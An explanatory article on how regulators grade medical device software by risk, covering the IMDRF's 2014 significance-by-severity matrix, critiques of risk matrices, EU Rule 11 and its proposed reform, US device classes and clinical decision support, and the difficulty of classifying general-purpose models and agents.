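# Risk tiers and autonomy levels for AI, from medical device software to general-purpose models

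## Medical device regulation and general-purpose AI: the background

Medical device regulation determines which health products other than medicines may be sold and what their makers must prove first. It covers bandages, heart valves, blood tests and a growing amount of software. Artificial intelligence entered the field in the 1990s, mostly as programs that read medical images, and regulators applied their existing rules to it. In the past few years, general-purpose models that attempt to answer almost anything a person types have reached clinics and patients' phones. Regulators grade medical software by its intended use, which nobody specified in advance for these models.

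### Why regulators grade devices, and who they are

Regulators sort medical devices by the harm they could do and demand more evidence as that harm grows. A clinical trial for every bandage would cost a great deal and protect hardly anyone, but a manufacturer's word alone is a poor basis for implanting a heart valve. In the United States, a device falls into one of three classes, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes as low, moderate and high risk. Manufacturers in every class have to register and report adverse events, but the review before sale depends on the class. Grading a device too low lets an untested product reach patients, while grading it too high can keep a useful one from them.

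In the United States, the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, part of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews medical devices. In the European Union, EU law sets the requirements, but no central agency checks most devices against them. The maker of a higher-risk device hires a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that a member state has designated to audit manufacturers and examine their evidence. With a certificate from the notified body, the maker can put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the Union. Makers of most of the lowest-risk devices declare themselves that their devices meet the requirements.

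Because the same software is sold in many countries, regulators also try to agree on vocabulary through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The forum is a voluntary group whose management committee includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, according to *International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF)*, a page from Singapore's regulator, HSA. *IMDRF emphasizes engagement, governance reform in new strategic plan* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that membership rose from 17 to 47 in four years. The forum's documents are not binding until a national authority adopts them. One of these, *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), supplies most of the terms that regulators now use for medical software and the scheme that sorts it into categories I to IV.

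### Devices made of software

The forum defines a medical device as any article that its manufacturer intends for use on human beings for a medical purpose, and whose main action is not that of a drug. Medical purposes include the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring and treatment of disease, as well as contraception and the disinfection of other devices. The definition covers a wide range of articles and explicitly names software. American law words its definition differently, but it also centers on articles intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.

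Software as a medical device (SaMD) is software intended to serve a medical purpose without being part of a hardware medical device. One example is a phone app that estimates a patient's risk of stroke from a questionnaire. SaMD can run on an ordinary phone or computer without making that hardware a medical device. Regulators treat the code that runs an infusion pump as part of the pump, because the pump cannot work without it, so that code is not SaMD.

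The two kinds of software were separated because regulators had based the older rules on how much energy a device transmits, how deeply it enters the body and how close it comes to sensitive organs. SaMD only produces information. It harms people through the decisions that doctors, patients or other machines make using that information, so a scheme for grading it has to look at those decisions. The IMDRF also noted that software, unlike a heart valve, changes often, behaves differently on different computers and spreads in copies outside the maker's control.

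Congress narrowed the American definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act excluded software functions intended for administration, for healthy living unrelated to disease, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying certain data. It also excluded some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The definition applies to each function, meaning one thing a product does for one purpose, so a single app can contain one function that is a device and another that is not. The FDA has authority only over the device functions. Under its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications*, it concentrates on those that could endanger a patient if they failed.

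### Intended use

Both definitions depend on the product's intended use, which is what the manufacturer means it to be used for. Regulators look for what they call objective intent, which they infer from the specifications, instructions and other information the manufacturer has published.

For example, suppose a company has a language model that can discuss symptoms fluently. It sells the model to medical schools as a simulated patient with chest pain, whom students practise questioning. It also offers the model to hospitals, where the model reads a real patient's notes and blood results and proposes a diagnosis. The code may be identical in both products. By the reasoning in the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a summary the agency wrote for its advisers, a training tool for health professionals is likely not a device. Software that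 analyses a particular patient and gives specific outputs for diagnosis is a device of the kind the agency concentrates on, so only the hospital product needs the FDA's attention before it goes on sale.

In the United States, a company cannot avoid regulation simply by choosing its words, because the agency can also infer intent from a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. If the simulated patient came with a button for importing real hospital records, the label "for training only" would be weaker evidence of intent. The forum's definition leaves less room for such inference because it relies on the specifications, instructions and information that the manufacturer provides.

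Some existing products are close to the line between wellness products and medical devices. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The feature analyses users' data and gives them personalised wellness recommendations, and according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, Dexcom said it did not require a premarket submission. The sensor is a medical device, but whether advice based on its readings is also medical depends largely on whether the advice is for managing a disease or for general wellness, a difference that a person with diabetes may not notice.

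### Risk

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. In everyday speech, "risk" means the chance that something goes wrong. In *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), the FDA explains that it aligned the vocabulary of its software guidance with the standard where it could.

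Suppose a program rates photographs of moles. In this invented example, one photographed mole in 200 is a melanoma, the program wrongly rates one melanoma in ten as harmless, and half of the patients it falsely reassures wait so long that the cancer spreads. Multiplying these three figures gives the probability of serious harm per photograph, which is one in 4,000. If a dermatologist uses the same program and catches four of every five melanomas it misses, the probability falls to one in 20,000. The program's code and the severity of the harm are the same in both cases.

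So the risk of a piece of software depends partly on things outside it. The IMDRF listed more than a dozen such influences, including how fragile the patient is, how heavily the user depends on the output, and how well the user can detect an error. The forum noted that only some of them show up in a product's intended use. A regulator also has to decide how much evidence to demand before the evidence exists, so it cannot wait for figures like those in the example. The forum therefore grouped the influences that a statement of intended use does reveal into two factors: how much the output matters to the healthcare decision and how serious the patient's situation is. The program's error rate does not affect its category but is considered afterwards, when the maker has to show that the product works.

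This method depends entirely on the statement of intended use, which determines whether the software is a device and which category the regulator assigns it.

### General-purpose models and agents

Most AI devices to date suit the method well. One of the FDA's examples of software it regulates analyses an image of a skin lesion and gives the user an assessment of the lesion's risk. A developer can collect several thousand such images with biopsy results, run the program on them and count the misses. If the images resemble those that patients and doctors will later submit, the count is a fair forecast of how the program will do. A photograph of something other than skin will get a worthless assessment, but the program can't produce any other kind of output, such as advice on insulin.

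A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and is released without a fixed list of uses. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on large collections of text, and often images, so that they learn to produce plausible continuations of whatever they receive. The same model can shorten a letter, correct a computer program, explain a biopsy report and suggest a dose. Developers call such a model a foundation model when companies build other products on it. The FDA gives the example of one foundation model used in two medical products: a program that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report.

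Products built on general-purpose models lack three of the skin program's properties. Their input is open, so users can type free text or attach whatever they have, in combinations that no developer saw during training. Their output is also open, and can differ even when the input is the same. The product's developers often did not make the model and may know little about its training data, which is so large that, according to the FDA, even the model's developers typically cannot know everything in it. The skin program can be wrong only about the risk of a lesion, but general-purpose models also produce hallucinations, which are false statements that read like true ones.

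An agent is a general-purpose model that someone has connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a hospital's ordering system, and given a goal. The model selects a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or a person stops it. A chatbot asked about a cough returns text, whereas an agent with the right connections could open the patient's record, order a chest X-ray, read the report and send a prescription to the pharmacy. Whoever sets up the agent decides whether a doctor approves each of those steps or sees only the outcome, and this arrangement can change without any change to the model.

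### The AI devices authorised so far

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 on the latest version. That version dates from 4 September 2026 and covers decisions up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list has 42 authorisations for all the years up to 2015 and 335 for 2025 alone. Radiology accounts for 1,230 devices, about three quarters. All but 61 of the 1,614 came through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

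The figure is a minimum because the agency compiles the list largely by searching public summaries for AI terms. IntuitionLabs quotes the agency's warning that the list is not comprehensive.

Mesko found no device on the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* that uses generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. The Congressional Research Service had reached the same conclusion in June, more cautiously, and MedTech Dive wrote in August only that "most" authorised AI devices do not use it. The list cannot quite settle the matter, because in a 2025 version the FDA was still asking companies to mention language models in their public summaries so that it could identify such devices later. If there are exceptions, they are few. The nearest publicly known candidate is an app for patients from the company RecovryAI, which received the FDA's breakthrough designation in March 2026.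 The designation gives a product priority in review but does not permit its sale.

General-purpose technology has nonetheless begun to enter medical devices as a component of products with narrow functions. IntuitionLabs describes a 2026 clearance for an Aidoc product that uses a foundation model for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Device law allows this because it regulates functions, and a function can be narrow even when the underlying model is not. A regulator can therefore grade the triage product by its intended use, like any other device.

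This suggests grading each product built on a model instead of the model itself. That approach works as long as the stated function fairly describes what people do with the product. It works much less well for a chatbot that is sold for no particular purpose but that people consult about chest pain, or for an agent whose next task is not yet known. The FDA has started to look for alternatives. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that does not set policy, proposes for discussion a grid that scores a function on how independently it acts and on the harm from relying on a wrong output. The grid still needs a function to score, so it is unclear whether a scheme that grades uses can grade a model whose uses are open-ended.

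## The 2014 matrix: significance of the output against severity of the condition

The IMDRF published its scheme for sorting medical software in September 2014, in a document usually known as N12. A manufacturer first writes a definition statement that describes the significance of the software's output, the severity of the patient's situation, and the functions critical to the software's purpose. The first two factors determine the software's category in a nine-cell table, from I (low impact) to IV (very high impact). The list of functions does not affect this initial category, but manufacturers use it later to judge whether the category still fits when they change the software.

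### Three levels of significance and three of severity

The level of significance depends on what people do with the output. Software counts as treating or diagnosing if its output will lead to an immediate or near-term action. This level includes programs that deliver therapy through another device and programs that screen for or detect a disease. Software counts as driving clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment. Such a program might help a doctor use a drug safely, predict a patient's risk of a disease, sort patients by urgency or pick up early signs of illness. Software counts as informing clinical management if its output will not lead to any immediate or near-term action, as when it lists treatment options or gathers a patient's data in one place.

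A situation is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It typically involves a life-threatening disease, a need for major treatment, fragile patients such as children, and sometimes too little time for the user to reflect on the output. In a serious situation, accuracy spares patients unnecessary procedures such as biopsies, or timely treatment prevents irreversible damage. The disease progresses moderately and is often curable, and there is normally time to notice a mistake. In a non-serious situation, the disease progresses slowly and predictably. It may not be curable, but minor, usually non-invasive treatment keeps it under control.

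| Role of the output | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

### A table that adds

The forum gives no formula for the table, but a simple sum reproduces all nine cells. Score significance 0 for informing, 1 for driving and 2 for treating or diagnosing. Score severity 0 for non-serious, 1 for serious and 2 for critical. Then

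category = significance + severity, with a minimum of I.

Software that drives decisions in a critical situation scores 1 + 2 = 3, so it is in category III. The minimum affects only the bottom right cell, where the sum is zero.

Adding the scores in this way treats one step of severity as equal to one step of significance. Software that diagnoses a serious condition therefore falls in the same category as software that drives decisions about a critical one. The forum does not explain why the two steps should be equal.

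Expected harm is instead a product, the probability of harm times its size. Significance is a rough proxy for the probability that a wrong output hurts someone, since nobody may be in a position to intervene when software itself treats a patient. Suppose this probability is 1 for software that treats or diagnoses, 0.3 for software that drives decisions and 0.1 for software that informs them. Suppose the resulting harm is 1,000 units in a critical situation, 30 in a serious one and 1 in a non-serious one. These invented figures give the following expected harm per wrong output, with the 2014 category in brackets.

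| Role of the output | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | 1,000 (IV) | 30 (III) | 1 (II) |
| Drives clinical management | 300 (III) | 9 (II) | 0.3 (I) |
| Informs clinical management | 100 (II) | 3 (I) | 0.1 (I) |

Software that informs decisions in a critical situation now has more than three times the expected harm of software that diagnoses in a serious one, but it is in a lower category. Within Category II alone, expected harm varies by a factor of 100.

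Other figures would suit the table better, because adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities if the scores are logarithms. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes an International Maritime Organization table in which users add a frequency index to a severity index, and the total behaves like the logarithm of the risk. If every step on either of the IMDRF's scales multiplied expected harm by ten, the 2014 categories would never rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The forum attached no magnitudes to its levels, so nobody can check whether the steps are that even. There is some reason to doubt that they are. A missed stroke is far more serious than a mismanaged migraine, but the steps in significance may be smaller, because doctors sometimes act on software that was only supposed to inform them.

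### How the forum applies the table

The IMDRF illustrates category IV with software that analyses images from patients with acute stroke. The software has to tell a blocked blood vessel from a bleeding one, because a patient with a blockage may need clot-dissolving drugs at once, and those drugs can make a bleed worse. The output determines the treatment, the condition can kill and there is little time, so the software gets the highest rating for both significance and severity.

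Two examples about skin lesions involve the same disease but differ in the software's role. The first program maps a lesion's growth patterns and identifies the lesion as malignant or benign, which puts the program in category IV. The second takes pictures of the lesion or monitors its growth, to supplement the other information a healthcare provider uses for the diagnosis. Because it aids the diagnosis but doesn't make it, it belongs in category III.

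The category drops by one step because of the role the manufacturer states for the clinician, regardless of how well the clinician performs it. In the earlier mole example, a dermatologist who caught four of every five melanomas that the program missed cut the probability of serious harm by four fifths. A hurried dermatologist who caught none of them would not reduce it, but the software would be in category III in both cases.

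If the definition statement covers several situations or conditions, the software takes the highest category that any of them would give. The forum's example is a program that combines test results to recommend diagnoses in areas such as kidney function, cardiac risk and anaemia. Some of these conditions may be non-serious, but the serious ones put the whole program in category II. This rule is a problem for a general-purpose model with no fixed list of uses.

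The other rule is that if lay users, meaning people without medical training, use software in a serious situation without support from specialised professionals, the manufacturer should treat the situation as critical. In the additive reading this adds one point, so a program that drives decisions moves from category II to III, and one that treats or diagnoses moves from III to IV. The rule makes sense because the definition of a serious situation relies on the user being able to detect a wrong recommendation, and a patient alone at home may lack the knowledge to do so even with enough time.

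The forum does not seem to apply this rule to its own examples. One program calculates how much insulin a diabetic patient should take with a meal. The forum places it in category II, as an aid to treating a condition that is not normally time-critical. If patients use it on their own, the situation should count as critical, which would put the program in category III. Another program uses a phone's microphone to detect interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to wake the sleeper. The forum places it in category III, but the rule would put it in IV if people use it at home without support. Perhaps the forum assumed that a doctor was supervising in both cases, though neither example mentions one.

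### Cases that fit the definitions badly

Tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears, is also hard to classify. The forum's example is a program that plays sounds to treat or reduce the effects of tinnitus "for which minor therapeutic intervention is useful". Needing only minor intervention is one of the marks of a non-serious condition, which would put the program in category II. The forum puts it in category III because the condition may be moderate in progression, which is a mark of a serious one. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the document has no rule for choosing between them.

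The matrix can also hide inconsistent classifications, as it does for a program that predicts a person's risk of stroke or heart disease. The forum labels the program as informing decisions in a critical situation, but its explanation describes software that detects early signs of a disease in a situation that is not time-critical. By the definitions, such software drives decisions in a serious situation. The two classifications differ on both factors but both give category II, because one step up in significance offsets one step down in severity (0 + 2 = 1 + 1).

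Disagreements do not always cancel out in this way. Another example is software that collects data from wearable sensors on elderly patients with several chronic conditions, identifies a fast heart rate or signs of a respiratory infection, and tells the patient's caregivers. Identifying early signs of disease is part of the definition of driving clinical management, and these patients are plausibly a fragile population, which points to a critical situation. That reading gives category III. The forum chose category I, reasoning that the software merely aggregates data and will not trigger any near-term action. But caregivers would presumably act on an alert about a possible chest infection.

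These may be slips, and the document offers its examples only as illustrations. But a manufacturer who reasons from the definitions and a competitor who copies the nearest example can, in good faith, end up two categories apart. Informing and driving have proved particularly hard to distinguish. A proposed revision of EU device law also relies on this distinction, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* warns that the vague wording invites different interpretations.

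### What the category leaves out

Many of the influences on safety that the IMDRF listed in 2014 are not separate factors in determining the software's category. They include how much users rely on the output, how well they can spot errors, how easy the software is to use, and whether users can see the inputs and methods behind the output. Others are the strength of the clinical evidence, the complexity of the underlying model, the benefit compared with existing practice, and the platform the software runs on.

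Suppose one program estimates a risk using a published formula that a doctor could check by hand, and another estimates the same risk for the same patients using a neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow. Both receive the same category if their makers state the same intended use. The forum reasons that the category measures how much depends on accurate information, and a patient with a suspected stroke needs the right answer whatever method produces it. Transparency still affects how the manufacturer should design, test and explain the product.

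The separation is less clear for error detection, because the severity levels already build in an assumption about it. The forum assumes that users can catch wrong recommendations when a condition is not urgent or its treatment is non-invasive. But extra time helps only users who can check the output independently. It does not protect against two problems the forum warns about elsewhere in the same document: people without sufficient skill may not question inaccurate output, and users can come to over-rely on software as they get used to it.

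The manufacturer also has considerable influence over the category, because the category rests mainly on the manufacturer's own account of intended use, as *Implementing the human right to science* emphasises. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the layout of a risk matrix may, consciously or not, favour estimates that attract less scrutiny. Software manufacturers know the layout of the 2014 table, and the choice between "drives" and "informs" can depend on a few words.

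### The case against risk matrices, and the reply

Engineers, armies and hospitals have long used similar matrices, usually with frequency on one axis and severity on the other. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed their mathematical properties and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Very different risks can share a rating, and a smaller risk can receive a higher rating than a larger one. Different users can give the same risk opposite ratings, because choosing a level takes subjective judgement. The 2014 matrix appears to have this last problem too, judging by the sensor software for elderly patients.

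Cox's most serious objection applies when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. In a table where frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are split into low and high at 0.5, a hazard that is low on both axes rates as low risk, and one that is high on a single axis rates as medium. If the frequency and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75, a hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.10 rates as medium, but its expected harm (frequency times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with frequency 0.40 and severity 0.35 rates as low, but its expected harm is 0.14. Every hazard rated medium in this example has a lower expected harm than every hazard rated low, so a manager would do better choosing between them at random than following the table.

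It is less certain how often this happens in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested the objection using Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated, at −0.81, as the objection requires. The low-risk category covered a thousandfold range of calculated risks, which confirmed the complaint about poor resolution. But the matrix did not rank any medium risk below a low one in the observed data. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

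This literature does not transfer directly to medical software. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, note that most theoretical critiques address matrices with numerical scales and that little has been written about qualitative ones. The 2014 matrix is qualitative and has no frequency axis. A similar correlation is still plausible, because doctors have good reason to make life-and-death decisions themselves and leave minor complaints to an app. Products would then cluster along the diagonal from "informs, critical" to "treats, non-serious". All three cells on that diagonal are category II, so the matrix would not separate the most common products from one another.

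Defenders of matrices reply that the tables only need to be good enough for deciding which risks to examine more closely. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends using them early in a project for rough screening, so that detailed analysis can focus on the most significant issues. It points out that a single cell can cover a hundredfold range of risk when each level is ten times the one below, and advises against using a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) showed that logarithmic axes separate hazards better when their risks vary widely. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and describes work on a tool that uses fully quantitative methods.

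The reply is fairly convincing for the forum's intended use. A regulator sorting new software does not yet have the probabilities that a quantitative tool needs, and hardly anyone would dispute that a stroke program deserves more scrutiny than one that stores old blood pressure readings. The argument is weaker for products near a boundary between categories, especially once a government attaches legal obligations to them. The forum stated that a category does not imply any particular regulatory controls.

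### What the forum added in 2025

The IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), or N81, addresses much of what the 2014 category omits. It applies to all software that is a medical device or part of one, including code inside hardware. Manufacturers should consider who will use the software, where, and at what point in the patient's care, as well as where its inputs come from. They should also describe how independently the software operates, how far users can evaluate its logic, and whether it can change itself after release.

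There is no broad consensus on how to calculate the probability that software will fail, so the forum also recommends setting it to 1 when it is unknown. The manufacturer then estimates risk from how severe the harm would be and, where possible, how likely other factors make it. The 2014 table implicitly uses a similar approach, since a program's category does not depend on its error rate.

The added detail can change which version of a program appears riskier. IMDRF describes two versions of a program that relieves pain. One is for cancer patients on chemotherapy, who use it alongside prescribed painkillers, and the other is for patients with osteoarthritis who cannot take other pain relief. Cancer is the more serious disease, but IMDRF suggests that the osteoarthritis version may carry the higher risk, because those patients have no alternative if the software fails. The 2014 severity scale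 would rank the cancer version higher, because it grades the patient's condition and not the consequences of losing the software's help.

Another example is software that searches health records for signs of prediabetes, an early stage on the way to diabetes. A clinician reviews every patient the software flags but never hears about the others, which creates a new way for a patient to be missed. The forum still considers the overall impact modest, because the condition is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to notice it. No single feature determines the overall impact, including whether the users are trained. The forum notes that adding clinicians to the intended users of a heart failure monitor may reduce some hazards, but the software then has to communicate clearly with both clinicians and patients.

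The forum described these features but chose not to build a new table from them. It said that the features depend on one another and carry unequal weight, so completely rigid categories may be neither possible nor beneficial. National authorities also have different laws and philosophies of risk, and the forum did not want to prescribe a single "correct" category for any device. The point about unequal weight fits poorly with the 2014 matrix, in which a step up on one scale always offsets a step down on the other. Yet the forum stated that the new document supplements the old one rather than replacing it.

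That statement answered a complaint from industry. In April 2024 the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) commented on a draft and reported "widespread confusion" about whether the table was being withdrawn. Its *IMDRF SaMD WG Comment Form* (2024) proposed a sentence to rule this out, and the final version contains it almost word for word. EFPIA also asked how a program's ability to learn after release should affect its category (I to IV). The final document has no rule for that, so a manufacturer can now describe a self-updating program in far more detail than in 2014 and still reach the same category.

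## What a risk category leads to in law

A category from I to IV has no legal effect until a government gives it one. In the IMDRF's *Implementation Report* (2025), nine authorities say they follow all relevant elements of the 2014 document: Australia, Brazil, China, the European Union, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom say they follow it in part.

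These are the authorities' own assessments, and the practices behind them differ widely. Australia's regulations stay fairly close to the matrix. They classify diagnostic software by the seriousness of the disease and place it one class lower if the output goes to a health professional instead of the patient. The EU and the United States also count themselves among the nine, but neither treats a category as a legal class.

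### Rule 11 in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four classes, which in ascending order of risk are I, IIa, IIb and III. Of its 22 classification rules, Rule 11 usually decides the class of software. It has three parts:

- Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
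- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other medical software is in class I.

The first part grades the harm a decision could do but not how much the software contributes to the decision. A literal reading could put almost any cancer software in class III, even a program that only lists treatments, because choosing the wrong treatment can kill. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), known as MDCG 2019-11, restores the software's contribution, or significance, as a factor. The guidance, written by a group of member state representatives, includes a version of the 2014 matrix with an EU class in each cell.

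| 2014 category | EU class | Example in the guidance | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | III | Diagnoses acute stroke from images to decide treatment | Notified body audits the quality system and examines each device's documentation |
| III | IIb | Analyses a user's heartbeat to guide a physician's diagnosis | Notified body audits the quality system and samples the documentation |
| II | IIa | Ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA mutation | As for IIb, with a smaller sample |
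| I | IIa | None | As for category II |
| Outside the table | I | Estimates fertile days to help a user conceive | Maker's own declaration |

The four categories map to three classes, none of which is class I. Although cancer can be fatal, the chemotherapy program is in class IIa because it only informs the doctor's decision. That result comes from the guidance, not the wording of Rule 11. The Coordination Group describes its table as illustrative, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the regulation.

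Other rules can override the table, because the strictest applicable rule decides the class. The app that estimates fertile days is in class I when it helps people conceive, but software for contraception is in class IIb, even if it does the same calculation. The guidance also describes cognitive therapy software with a diagnostic function. If a specialist chooses the therapy after seeing the software's output, the software is in class IIa. But if the software adapts the treatment in response to its own diagnosis, Rule 22, which covers closed-loop systems, puts it in class III. The table alone would put it in class IIb, because the guidance treats depression as a serious condition, not a critical one.

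### What each European class costs

The step from class I to class IIa matters most to a small company because it brings in the notified body. *Reaching the last mile* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) lists a quality management system and clinical validation as requirements only from class IIa upwards. But the regulation also requires class I makers to run a quality system and evaluate clinical evidence, though no outside body normally checks this before the software goes on sale. The study notes that the evidence for a class I device may come from published literature.

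Changes also become more expensive in higher classes. The maker of a class I program can usually add a feature and only update the technical documentation, if the intended purpose and class stay the same. According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, a substantial change to software in class IIa or above typically requires another review by the notified body and more clinical evidence. This is a heavy burden for a maker that wants to replace the underlying model every few months. AI software in these classes also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

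### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

The law firm Gleiss Lutz describes Rule 11 as heavily criticised because it leaves virtually no medical device software in class I. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the rule as part of a wider reform of device law. Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, said the aim was to match the IMDRF's table and to avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* that she told a conference it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words".

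Lawyers disagree about how much the new wording would change. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) expects some software to move to a lower class and no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* argues that the amendments largely confirm the industry's existing conclusion that almost all such software belongs in class IIa or above. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, from the trade association COCIR, objects that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. Confusing informing with driving could put a product on the market without the certificate the regulation requires, whereas the same mistake has no direct legal consequence in the 2014 matrix.

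The proposal is not yet law. In June 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported that the member states had not yet agreed a position and that the European Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027. By early December, the Parliament's public health committee had approved a version that largely retains the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states also appear to have a position by now, because *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, criticises it for reducing independent checks. The current Rule 11 applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and that text takes effect.

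### Classes and routes in the United States

American law classifies a medical device according to which controls would give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Class I devices need only the general controls that apply to every class, such as honest labelling. Class II devices also need special controls written for their type of device, such as a particular performance test. Class III is for devices that general and special controls cannot make acceptably safe, or for which too little is known to tell whether they can. Makers of class III devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials of the device itself.

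Most class I devices and some class II devices need no review before sale. Most other class II devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the maker compares its product with an existing device, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For image-reading software, the data often come from running the program on stored scans, without a new clinical trial.

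A new type of device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in class III, however mild its risks. The maker can use the De Novo route to ask the FDA for class I or II instead, but has to show that general or special controls would be enough. If the agency agrees, it creates a new device type with its own controls, and later products can use the first device as their predicate.

A device's class therefore depends partly on what the FDA has authorised before, which the 2014 matrix does not consider. In 2018 the agency granted De Novo requests for two AI programs. ContaCT, from Viz.AI, checks brain scans for a blocked vessel and alerts a specialist. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for an eye disease caused by diabetes, without needing a doctor to interpret them. Both would plausibly fall in category III of the matrix, ContaCT because it drives decisions in a critical situation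 and IDx-DR because it diagnoses a serious condition. The FDA put both in class II, although a category I program of an entirely new type could start in class III.

The routes differ in review time and fees. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, on a De Novo request within 150 and on a premarket approval within 180 if no advisory committee is involved. These targets exclude the time a maker spends answering the agency's questions. By statute, the standard fee is 4.5% of the premarket approval fee for a 510(k) and 30% for a De Novo request. The FDA also expects more software documentation if a failure could present a probable risk of death or serious injury. This test resembles the severity scale but does not use the IMDRF's categories.

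One FDA guidance document did use the categories. In 2017 the agency adopted the IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device: Clinical Evaluation*, which advised makers that independent review of their clinical evidence mattered more in the higher categories. The FDA withdrew this guidance in January 2026. The withdrawal didn't change any device's class, because the classes were never based on the categories. But American developers can no longer cite it to argue for how much clinical evidence a product needs based on its category, and in American practice the matrix is now mainly a shared vocabulary. The United States' claim to have implemented the IMDRF's documents dates from September 2025, before the withdrawal.

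### Decision support that is not a device

The Cures Act's exclusion for software that gives recommendations to health professionals, known as clinical decision support, takes a product out of the American classes altogether. The law firm Covington sets out the four conditions that the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals.
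2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about a patient or more general.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

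None of the conditions mentions how ill the patient is. The chemotherapy program in class IIa in Europe might therefore not be a device in the United States, if it uses written test results instead of the scans and shows the oncologist why it ranks one drug above another. The fourth condition concerns whether users can see the reasoning behind an output, which affects safety but is not considered in the 2014 category.

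On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on how it interprets these conditions. The 2022 version treated software that gave one specific answer, instead of a list of options, as a device. Developers found this hard to follow when only one option made clinical sense. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements in such cases, a policy known as enforcement discretion, as long as the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that suggests a particular approved drug for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms and history. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how developers should decide whether only one option is "clinically appropriate".

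Law firms disagree about the legal effect of the guidance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* reads it as allowing software that gives a single recommendation to count as "non-device". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, read it as saying that such software still fails the third condition but that the FDA chooses not to regulate it. Covington agrees with the second reading, which the words "enforcement discretion" support. The difference matters little to a developer unless the FDA changes this policy, which it could do without a change in the statute.

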